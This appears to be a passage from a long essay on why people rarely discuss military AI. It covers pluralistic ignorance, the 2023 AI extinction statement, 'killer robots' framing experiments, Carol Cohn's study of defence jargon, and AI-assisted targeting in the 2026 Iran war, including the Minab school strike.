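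In a simplified version of the model, where private attitudes never change and people infer others' views only from what they see, silence can last indefinitely. Everyone stays quiet if the penalty for speaking is high enough, and at lower penalties the supporters of one norm may speak while the other side stays silent. Which side falls silent sometimes depends on where the population started. This is closest to the usual account, in which misperception keeps an unpopular norm in place.

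In the fuller version, which simulates 10,000 people whose attitudes can change, pluralistic ignorance rises to a peak and then disappears. It can appear even when everyone speaks honestly. Early on, a few people change their minds, but too few act differently for others to notice, so guesses about public opinion lag behind actual opinion. The old norm may survive even after the misperception has gone. Pressure to conform sustains the norm in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and dissent is punished, while sincere believers sustain it in "loose" cultures, which tolerate dissent. The misperception peaks higher and sooner in loose cultures, and lasts longer in tight ones.

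In loose cultures, Gavrilets and colleagues recommend explaining the benefits of the new norm and publishing accurate polls, since people are slow to update their guesses about what others think. In tight cultures, they recommend making it less risky to speak, through anonymity or legal protection, because change can spread quickly once a visible minority supports it. In a loose country, most people risk only some embarrassment by talking about autonomous weapons. But an engineer at an arms company could lose their job, so anonymity might matter more at such companies, whatever the country.

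The model is theoretical and not based on data. The researchers chose the formulas linking cultural tightness to behaviour because they were simple and plausible, and said they should be checked against real cultures. In the main model, everyone sees the same average behaviour, whereas real people mostly see what their friends do. When the researchers added social networks, local pockets of pluralistic ignorance could persist.

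The length of a round in the model depends on how often a subject comes up. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 rounds would take 50 to 100 days for recycling, which people face several times a day, but 10 to 40 years for abortion, which politically engaged people come across weekly or monthly. Military AI probably comes up less often than abortion. If the model is roughly right, a mistaken belief about what others think of military AI could last for decades simply because people have so few chances to correct it.

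### What climate surveys can and cannot show

Most large surveys of this kind are about climate change. Gavrilets and colleagues cite one covering 125 countries, in which 69 percent of people said they would give some of their income to fight climate change, but people thought support was much lower.

In 2025 the World Risk Poll asked people in 140 countries how serious a threat climate change was and, for the first time, how serious they believed others thought it was. Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* reports that 51 percent of Americans called it a very serious threat, while 10 percent believed most other Americans would say so. Across high-income countries the figures were 49 and 20 percent. The gap was no larger than five points in any other income group.

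These gaps overstate how badly people misjudge each other. If 49 percent of people in rich countries see climate change as a very serious threat, then someone who believes that most people there don't is right. Suppose 51 percent of Americans were very worried and every American guessed 45 percent. Each guess would be only six points too low, but nobody would say that most Americans were very worried, so the gap would be 51 points. When asked whether climate change is at least a somewhat serious threat, large majorities everywhere said yes and believed that others agreed. Americans probably do underestimate how strongly others feel, but a 41-point gap doesn't mean that their guesses are off by 41 points.

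An Irish survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people avoids much of this problem because everyone rated their own worry about climate change, farmers' worry and the general public's. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) reports that every group underestimated the public's worry and willingness to act. Everyone except farmers also underestimated farmers. But the more worried people were, the more worried they thought others were, and this false consensus was stronger than pluralistic ignorance. If the same holds for military AI, the people most likely to raise the subject will misjudge their audience least.

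Gallup suggests that underestimating others' concern makes people less willing to voice their own. That is plausible, and the vaccine example gives it some support, but a survey of beliefs can't establish it. People may instead misjudge others' views on the climate because they seldom talk about it. To find out which causes which, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group what others really think and see whether its members then talk more than people who were told nothing. Ideally they would count conversations, since people who say they are willing to talk may not do so.

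### What people believe others think about AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments on about 250 people each. Participants consistently thought that others were less positive about AI than they really were, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The effects were medium-sized. The result supports the general idea that people act on mistaken beliefs about what others think. But this particular mistake should give people who fear AI less reason to hide their fear, because they would overestimate how many others share it.

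That inference is limited because the research was about adopting AI. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot, assume the neighbours distrust it, and also assume those neighbours never think about autonomous weapons. A brief search found no study that asked people how worried they believe others are about an AI catastrophe. It is unclear whether anyone has asked the same question about autonomous weapons.

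One anecdote supports the idea that people misjudge how concerned others are. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that prioritises extinction risk, published the results under the headline *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. If people who work on the subject misjudged the public, members of the public may well misjudge one another. But specialists spend much of their time hearing from critics and from each other, so the public may not share their mistake.

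Anyone who runs the missing survey will have to consider that people may misreport their own views. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* describes an anonymous survey in which 60 percent of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates said they used AI tools. Students may have misreported their own use, so if they say something different about other students, their guesses about others could be the more honest answer. The bias could run the other way with worry. If people exaggerate their fear of extinction to pollsters, someone who guesses that others are fairly calm may be right.

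Two other facts make pluralistic ignorance about AI less likely in the United States than it would have been a few years ago. The press has widely reported the 2026 polls in which most Americans feared AI. Concern about AI is also bipartisan, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, so people have less reason to hide it from their own side than Republicans who support vaccines have to hide their support. But Americans have also had plenty of climate polls to read, and many still misjudge each other's views on climate change.

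A worried person may also be right to expect an unenthusiastic listener. Most voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top issues. Someone could correctly guess that a friend is worried but would rather talk about something else, and so say nothing. Telling such people that most Americans share their fear would not help much. A useful survey would ask people how worried they think others are and, separately, whether they think others want to discuss it. Pluralistic ignorance is a reasonable guess about why the public is quiet on military AI, but almost all the good evidence for it comes from other subjects.

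### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Researchers and company executives have a better-documented history of keeping such worries private. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this and create common knowledge.

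A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If each person in the invented village had received a private letter with the true figure, a villager might still wonder whether the neighbours had read theirs. A show of hands removes that doubt because everyone can see everyone else looking. A public list of names does something similar for a profession.

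Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who first proposed the statement according to CNN (2023), had given a somewhat different account a month earlier. In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalled assuming that other researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he had decided that the reasons were mostly cultural. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and many didn't know the arguments for the risk. Krueger had assumed his colleagues were silent because they had considered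 the risk and weren't worried, which is a typical step towards pluralistic ignorance. But if they had never considered it, they weren't hiding a worry, and a list of names would have to make them think about the risk for the first time.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey from the year before, helps to decide between the two accounts. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers who study language and AI what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. The 327 people covered by the results were about 5 percent of the field's active researchers, and Americans were over-represented. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder wording.

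So Hendrycks was right that there were more than a handful, though a third is still a minority. The same researchers judged their colleagues' views fairly well on related questions. Fifty-eight percent thought that artificial general intelligence should be an important concern for the field, and their guesses also showed a field split near the middle. They guessed much worse on other subjects. For example, they expected 47 percent to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London, which suggests that the existential threat is not what concerns most of them. The statement probably revealed a large minority that many colleagues had thought was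 tiny.

*Pluralistic ignorance*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes a broader definition of the term from the psychologists Sargent and Newman, in which members of a group wrongly believe that others differ from them, whether or not those members form a majority. If a third of a group were worried but thought they were only a twentieth, they would come much closer to fitting this definition than the usual one.

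Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign. He told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did not call for a pause.

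More than 350 people signed the statement at first, including Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, did not, and neither did Meta's executives. People from outside AI also signed, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Staff confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

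According to Roose, the centre first showed the text to a few famous experts, including Hinton, and the text then reached the big companies, where some employees signed. This resembles the cascade that Gavrilets and colleagues expect once a visible minority has formed, because each new name showed later readers that more of their colleagues shared the worry. Hinton had already left Google that month so that he could talk more freely about the dangers.

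Critics doubted that the signatures showed sincere worry. Meyer argued that the vague text suited the companies because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit them. The linguist Emily Bender said that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, which answers Bender better than it answers Meyer. If a chief executive has a commercial reason to sign, outsiders can't tell much from the signature about the executive's private views. Signatures from professors with no shares to sell were better evidence of sincere worry, and so was Hinton's resignation.

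Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety also pointed to a change of tone in Washington. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked about everyone dying from AI, and that sort of ridicule makes people keep quiet. Now a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk. But the centre was writing only a week after the statement, and a government research plan takes longer than that to prepare. Altman and two other chief executives had also met President Biden earlier in May. The statement probably helped to make the subject respectable, but attitudes had already begun to change.

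Later campaigners were willing to ask for more. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists an October 2025 statement in which the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. People may have found it easier to sign such a statement after 2023, though AI had also become much more capable by 2025.

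Trippenbach and colleagues regard the 2023 statement as the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention, but in their figures, searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after it too. This counts against the hope that the statement would get the public talking. It is weaker evidence about whether experts became readier to speak, because a change in how a few hundred researchers talk to colleagues and ministers would not show up in search figures for whole countries. People can also discuss a one-sentence warning without looking anything up.

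The low figures also don't show that the public was free of pluralistic ignorance, because the statement was poorly suited to correcting it. The signatories were scientists, executives and other prominent people, and the single sentence did not mention autonomous weapons. A truck driver could learn from Hinton's signature what Hinton thought about extinction, but not what his own friends, the people he would have to raise the subject with, thought about drone swarms.

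## Science fiction, ridicule and the name "killer robots"

Someone can worry about military AI, know that their friends worry too, and still not mention it because it sounds like the plot of a film. Writers on autonomous weapons often blame science fiction for this. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered how different the debate would be if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

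### What films might do to a conversation

The complaint combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Films may make the danger seem unreal, so that people treat a news story about armed drones like a story about time travel. They may make speakers afraid of looking foolish. They may also focus attention on humanoid machines that hate us, when the scenarios that worry researchers involve small drones and errors in nuclear warning systems. An engineer who works on drones won't think they are unreal or expect them to hate anyone, but may still dread looking foolish to colleagues by mentioning Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

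The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* takes the opposite view. Hardly anyone has seen an autonomous weapon, so people's only images of one may come from films. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, when asked for their impressions of AI, described watching science fiction. They mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the robot boy in *A.I.* Without these films, many of them might have had less to say about AI.

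Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, came up with his own image when he talked to AP reporters about losing his job. He described a train of driverless trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. To talk about machines killing people, he used *The Terminator* instead. "People relate to that," he said, according to Boston 25 News. He doesn't seem to have been embarrassed, and he treated the film as something he and the reporter had in common.

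The film may not be why he felt he could do nothing about AI. In three experiments, described in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian stories reduce political efficacy, people's sense that they can make a difference. The stories did make people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Dystopian fiction is often about cruel governments, so the result may not carry over to robot films. But it fits *The Terminator* rather well, since the humans in it fight back with guns rather than negotiate a treaty. A viewer could come away ready to fight but unsure what a truck driver could usefully do about drones.

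### The label experiments

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changes what people think. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults for her on May 10–12, 2013. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots,' support for new ban* (2013) reports that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons (39 percent strongly) and nearly 20 percent were unsure. Opposition reached 73 percent among active-duty military personnel, though a sample of this size would normally include only a handful.

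Carpenter described the experiment on the blog Duck of Minerva. In one question, half the sample read dry military language about weapons and the other half read about "lethal robots". In another, half gave their opinion of a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half of a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She was testing whether the vivid words would frighten people or make the issue seem trivial. She found almost no effect, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error.

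The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, which implies about seven points for a comparison between two halves. So the experiment rules out a large effect on opinion but could easily have missed a shift of four or five points. The phrase may also have alarmed some people and amused others, and those opposite reactions could have cancelled out in the average.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves affect opinion, in a 2018 paper they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The order made no significant difference overall, and neither did the label. People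 who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans.

The paper probably doesn't independently confirm the 2013 result. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter says the 2013 survey had the same design, with film questions asked before or after the others, so both publications seem to analyse the same answers. Watching the films also may not be what made fans more opposed. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched over their lives, and people who seek out stories about dangerous machines may already have been uneasy about them. Still, the biggest fans were the most opposed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if killer-robot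 films made the danger look unreal.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), a later experiment, used pictures as well as text in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Each person read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many problems, some read that it could "spell the end of humanity", and others read both claims or neither. Some people saw no picture, while others saw two virtual assistants, two friendly household robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). They then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

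The pictures of villains had no significant effect on their own. The text had a small effect: average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference reported as 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no such sentence. The combination of words and pictures also mattered slightly. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read the hopeful sentence beside the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when they read the frightening one beside the villains. These are the extremes of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so the real gap is probably smaller. If a picture of the Terminator made a warning look silly, the people who saw the villains with the frightening sentence should have been fairly relaxed about AI, but they were the least supportive of all.

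None of this rules out a deeper influence from films. Millar and Moon warn in *How to Engage the Public* (2015) that emotional wording and talk of robots as if they were people can bias surveys on autonomous weapons. Even a plain description of a machine that chooses whom to kill may bring the Terminator to mind, whatever noun the pollster uses. In that case, both halves of Carpenter's sample had the film in mind, and comparing them would not show its influence. The experiments also cover only Americans. Bode and colleagues note in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) that researchers know relatively little about how stories about AI affect different publics, and that most opinion studies look at a single country, usually a Western one.

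A bigger problem for explaining the silence about military AI is that all these experiments measured opinions given privately in an online questionnaire, where nobody could laugh at the respondents. In the model of pluralistic ignorance by Gavrilets and colleagues, a phrase could leave everyone's private attitude unchanged and still silence people by increasing *c*, the cost of speaking. To test this, researchers could ask people to bring up either "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" with a friend, count how many did, and ask the friends what they thought of the person for doing so.

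### Why campaigners chose the name

The best evidence that fear of ridicule keeps people quiet comes from professional campaigners. By 2007, according to Carpenter in *The SkyNet factor*, journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with the Terminator. When a group of concerned scientists, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they worried that the hype would lead people to dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. Ordinary people, who don't campaign against weapons for a living, might well hesitate too.

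The organisations changed their minds a few years later. Human Rights Watch (2015) credits its November 2012 report with helping to start the first wide public debate, and a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Carpenter counts six years between scientists' first warnings and the launch. She gives ridicule as the reason for the early refusals, but it can't explain the whole delay, because coalitions take time to build.

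By then the campaigners expected the jokes and decided to make them first. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared the choice to advice from a character in *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought it best to mention science fiction and then move on to the real world. Campaigners also told Carpenter that ordinary people would understand the phrase "killer robots", and that its purpose was always more to get into the news than to change opinion. With diplomats and military lawyers they said "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and their first press release explained that they were not talking about the Terminator.

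Critics objected almost at once. Greg McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify a complicated subject. *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) quotes his argument at length. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had said that some overheated language was part of a fundraising appeal. McNeal replied with examples of the organisation's own experts using the same phrases in videos and articles. He was right that the phrase "killer robots" was central to the campaign, but if the label experiment is even roughly correct, the phrase wasn't what frightened people.

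Others thought the name was too silly to frighten anyone. A reader of Carpenter's blog post warned that it would help opponents belittle the issue, and something like this happened when states met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss the weapons. By Carpenter's account, the only speakers who mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the debate were supporters of autonomous weapons who wanted to dismiss the campaign as hype. Nils Melzer, an expert from a Geneva security institute, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view. Carpenter plainly sympathises with the campaigners, but she was at the meeting, and her later paper, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), draws on interviews with them and observation of their events.

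The name can also put off people who have nothing against the campaign. A critic reviewing the documentary *Immoral Code* for Short of the Week found the slogan "Stop Killer Robots" memorable but "a little cheeky", and wrote that its irreverence almost discouraged further questions, because the critic assumed nobody needed to stop killer robots. The critic was surprised to learn that armies were developing such weapons. This is one person's reaction, but it suggests that Carpenter's survey may have missed this effect. Her respondents were presented with the idea of handing targeting decisions to machines, whereas someone who sees the slogan on a poster gets no such explanation.

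### From the open letter to "slaughterbots"

AI researchers began with more sober language. In 2015, two years after the campaign's launch, scientists and business leaders signed an open letter calling for a ban on "autonomous weapons", the researchers' own term. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, names Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signatories. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that kill people.

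"Slaughterbots" sounds even more like a comic book than "killer robots" does, but the film of that name shows the danger more accurately. Its drones have no feelings or plans. People program them to find and kill certain victims. Russell and three colleagues explained in 2018 that this mattered, as they had seen senior defence officials dismiss the risk because their experts did not believe in "the Skynet thing". The officials were rejecting a danger that the campaigners had not raised. A government can use a hundred thousand drones against a city without any of them being conscious or hating anyone.

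Members of the public seem to understand this better than those officials did, at least once somebody describes the weapons to them. Carpenter also asked her respondents to explain their answers in their own words. They mentioned malfunctions, machines' lack of a conscience, the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians, and dictators who could use the weapons against their own people. Few mentioned science fiction, though people don't always know where their fears come from. The respondents' concerns are close to those that lawyers raise in Geneva.

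Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, adds that American films and television show killer robots in many ways, not always as the end of the world. She suspects that the story of a robot uprising became the famous one because people were already uneasy about machines that kill on their own, which would make the films partly a symptom of that unease.

Film images are probably most misleading about AI targeting support, which involves no robot. Reynolds (2023) discusses the influence of popular culture alongside the "mundane" use of AI to process data and support decisions, and notes that the company Palantir said its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. Someone expecting a robot from a film could easily overlook a ranked list of targets on an officer's screen.

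### Whether people still laugh

Autonomous weapons are much harder to dismiss as science fiction now that they have reportedly killed people. In 2014 campaigners had to argue that such weapons were coming, but by November 2026 their use was in the news. Common Dreams, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Russia has been testing and deploying drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike targets without a human making the final decision, and that in July one of them hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

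Foundation Future Industries, an American robotics company, was in talks to supply the Israeli army with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for use in Gaza's tunnels, possibly including combat. Its president, Mike LeBlanc, told the *Financial Times* that he had "no question of the morality of building a 'Terminator'". He argued that a robot could spare a soldier from kicking in a door with a gunman behind it. Twelve years earlier, defenders of autonomous weapons brought up the Terminator to make their critics look hysterical, which is difficult to keep doing when a manufacturer uses the same word for its product.

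This probably makes the subject easier to raise than it was, although nobody seems to have measured how ridicule has changed over the years. The change may not extend to every scenario. Someone who mentions autonomous drones at dinner in late 2026 can point to a news report, but for the idea that two armies' software might start a war before anyone can stop it, there are still mostly films to point to. LeBlanc's remark may even reinforce the habit of looking for the wrong machine, because his robots have arms and legs and the weapon in Zaporizhzhia was a drone.

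## Military language, secrecy and distance from the killing

The language soldiers and contractors use may also make AI targeting support easy to overlook. They talk about target packages, courses of action and confidence intervals. Critics of the armed forces have long suspected that such language keeps people from noticing, and so from discussing, what weapons do to human bodies. The best-known study behind that suspicion is about nuclear weapons and is almost forty years old.

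### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984, the feminist scholar Carol Cohn joined 47 other college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Cohn couldn't understand how they discussed nuclear war so calmly. When the university's centre on defence technology and arms control invited her to stay, she spent a year there as a participant observer, attending lectures, talking with analysts, and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

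Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, named the group's language "technostrategic", a term that covers a way of thinking as well as a vocabulary. She chose it because nuclear strategy seemed to change whenever the technology did, and because strategists took their way of reasoning from technology, through mathematical modelling, systems analysis and game theory.

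Some of the vocabulary was euphemism. A "clean bomb" is a nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" destroys cities. Strategists usually called the people killed in one "collateral damage", but they used "fratricide", a word for killing a brother, when one warhead destroyed another from the same side. Other terms came from everyday life. Submarine crews called the compartment that held their nuclear missiles "the Christmas tree farm", and the president's yearly plan for producing warheads was "the shopping list".

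Cohn liked many of these men, and she found their language fun to speak. The more she used it, the less nuclear war frightened her. She attributed this partly to the abstract words and partly to the feeling that mastering the terms meant mastering the weapons. Speaking the language also led her to think like the people who would launch the missiles and no longer like those who would die.

For a while she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she learned to say "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements". They then talked to her at length, but she could no longer express what she cared about. Her plainest example is "peace". The nearest expert term, "strategic stability", refers to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist.

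Other questions were hard to ask because the strategists' calculations counted weapons and left people out. Cohn quotes a 1985 magazine article about a world in which each missile carries a single warhead and it takes roughly two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed," the article concludes. The attacker does have fewer missiles, but a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country while the attacker's is untouched. If each side instead has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, an attacker can destroy the other side's whole force with 20 missiles and keep 80, so the same reasoning favours striking first, again without considering how many people would die.

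This is why Cohn doubted that blunter words would help much. An analyst could say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" and still use a model in which the victims don't affect the result. She also suspected that the language had little influence on decisions and mostly served to justify what officials had decided for other reasons. Her study is therefore weaker evidence that euphemism makes war possible than its reputation suggests.

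Cohn's paper is also one person's account of one American centre. She arrived opposed to nuclear weapons, and her best evidence is about her own thinking. Members of the public who never learn the military language can't lose their fear by speaking it, but they may well expect to be treated as Cohn was when she spoke plain English. Someone who isn't sure how targeting support differs from an autonomous weapon could stay out of the conversation for that reason alone.

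### Euphemism, secrecy and distance

Euphemism, secrecy and distance, which people often blame together for public silence about war, work in different ways. If a press officer says "collateral damage" when she means dead children, a listener who knows the phrase can still understand her. If her superiors won't release the file on the strike, even that listener can't find out what it says. Distance can remain when the language is plain and the file is public. It can be physical, as when the officer who approved the strike was a thousand miles away. It can also be moral, which is the feeling that the killing was not really one's own act because an analyst, a lawyer, a computer program and a launch crew each did part of it.

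*Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker's (2026) essay on the war with Iran, describes a case that separates distance from secrecy and military language. Marc Garlasco, the campaigner who later defended the name "killer robots", was the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. He quit two weeks after the invasion to work for Human Rights Watch, and in Iraq he visited the crater left by one of his own strikes. He already knew the facts and the plain words for them, but he had never seen the place.

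### The Maven system

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Americans chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google took the contract but dropped the work after more than 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and Palantir then took it over.

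Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals together on one screen, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Baker pieced together the next steps from product demonstrations and instructions for military users. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across the screen through a row of columns, one for each stage of the process, much like a task on an office planning board. The software ranks the available weapons and the aircraft or ships that could deliver them, and an officer picks from the list. Depending on who is using it, Maven sends the plan to another officer for approval or passes it on to be carried out.

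About 2,000 people worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In later army exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume, and by 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Baker counts 6,000 American targets after three weeks, so O'Connor's figure may include Israeli strikes. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that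 leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Their mistake resembles the one Cohn found in the missile calculations, because a count of targets leaves out the dead and the purpose of the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed account is the *Los Angeles Times* article "Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school" (2026), in which unnamed officials describe the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Published death tolls differ, partly because some count only children.

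| Source | Everyone killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March, relayed by Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | no figure |
| Military Times, March | at least 168 | more than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Baker, March | 175 to 180 | most of the dead were girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

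Headlines have confused the total death toll with the number of children killed. The subtitle of Baker's essay gives 175 as the number of children killed, which is roughly his figure for all the dead. The headline of Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives 123 as the number of people killed, which is the number of children alone.

The school stood on land that was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. The main American intelligence database still listed the school as a military site. One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first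 day.

People had few chances to catch the error. The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, and the officials did not know whether a review would have saved it.

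They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as intended while its users rely on it for checks it doesn't make. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, which suggests that the check some staff were counting on did not exist before then.

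The Pentagon said only that the incident was still under investigation. Cooper said in March that humans made the final decision on what to attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes this was true of Minab. No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. United Nations investigators still found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

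Accounts conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest, and quoted officials who thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Baker argues that language models only summarise documents and answer questions, while older image-recognition software does the detecting. But Baker relied on public material about how Maven is built, which can't show what staff asked a chatbot in the last days of February. Nobody outside the investigation seems to know whether Claude processed anything about the school, how highly Maven ranked it, or how long the officer who approved the strike spent looking at the file.

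### Which barrier kept the public from discussing it

Euphemism probably mattered less in this war than in the seminars Cohn described. The military calls the steps between detecting something and destroying it the "kill chain", a term Baker describes as remarkably honest. According to ProPublica, Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority as the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection work.

The political scientist Paul Musgrave reread Cohn in light of the war while teaching a course on nuclear weapons in Doha. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, he finds that the sterile world she described has given way to a cruder one, in which presidents threaten on social media to end civilisation. He calls this "defense id", after Freud's name for raw instinct, and thinks it exposes what Cohn assumed the strategists would hide.

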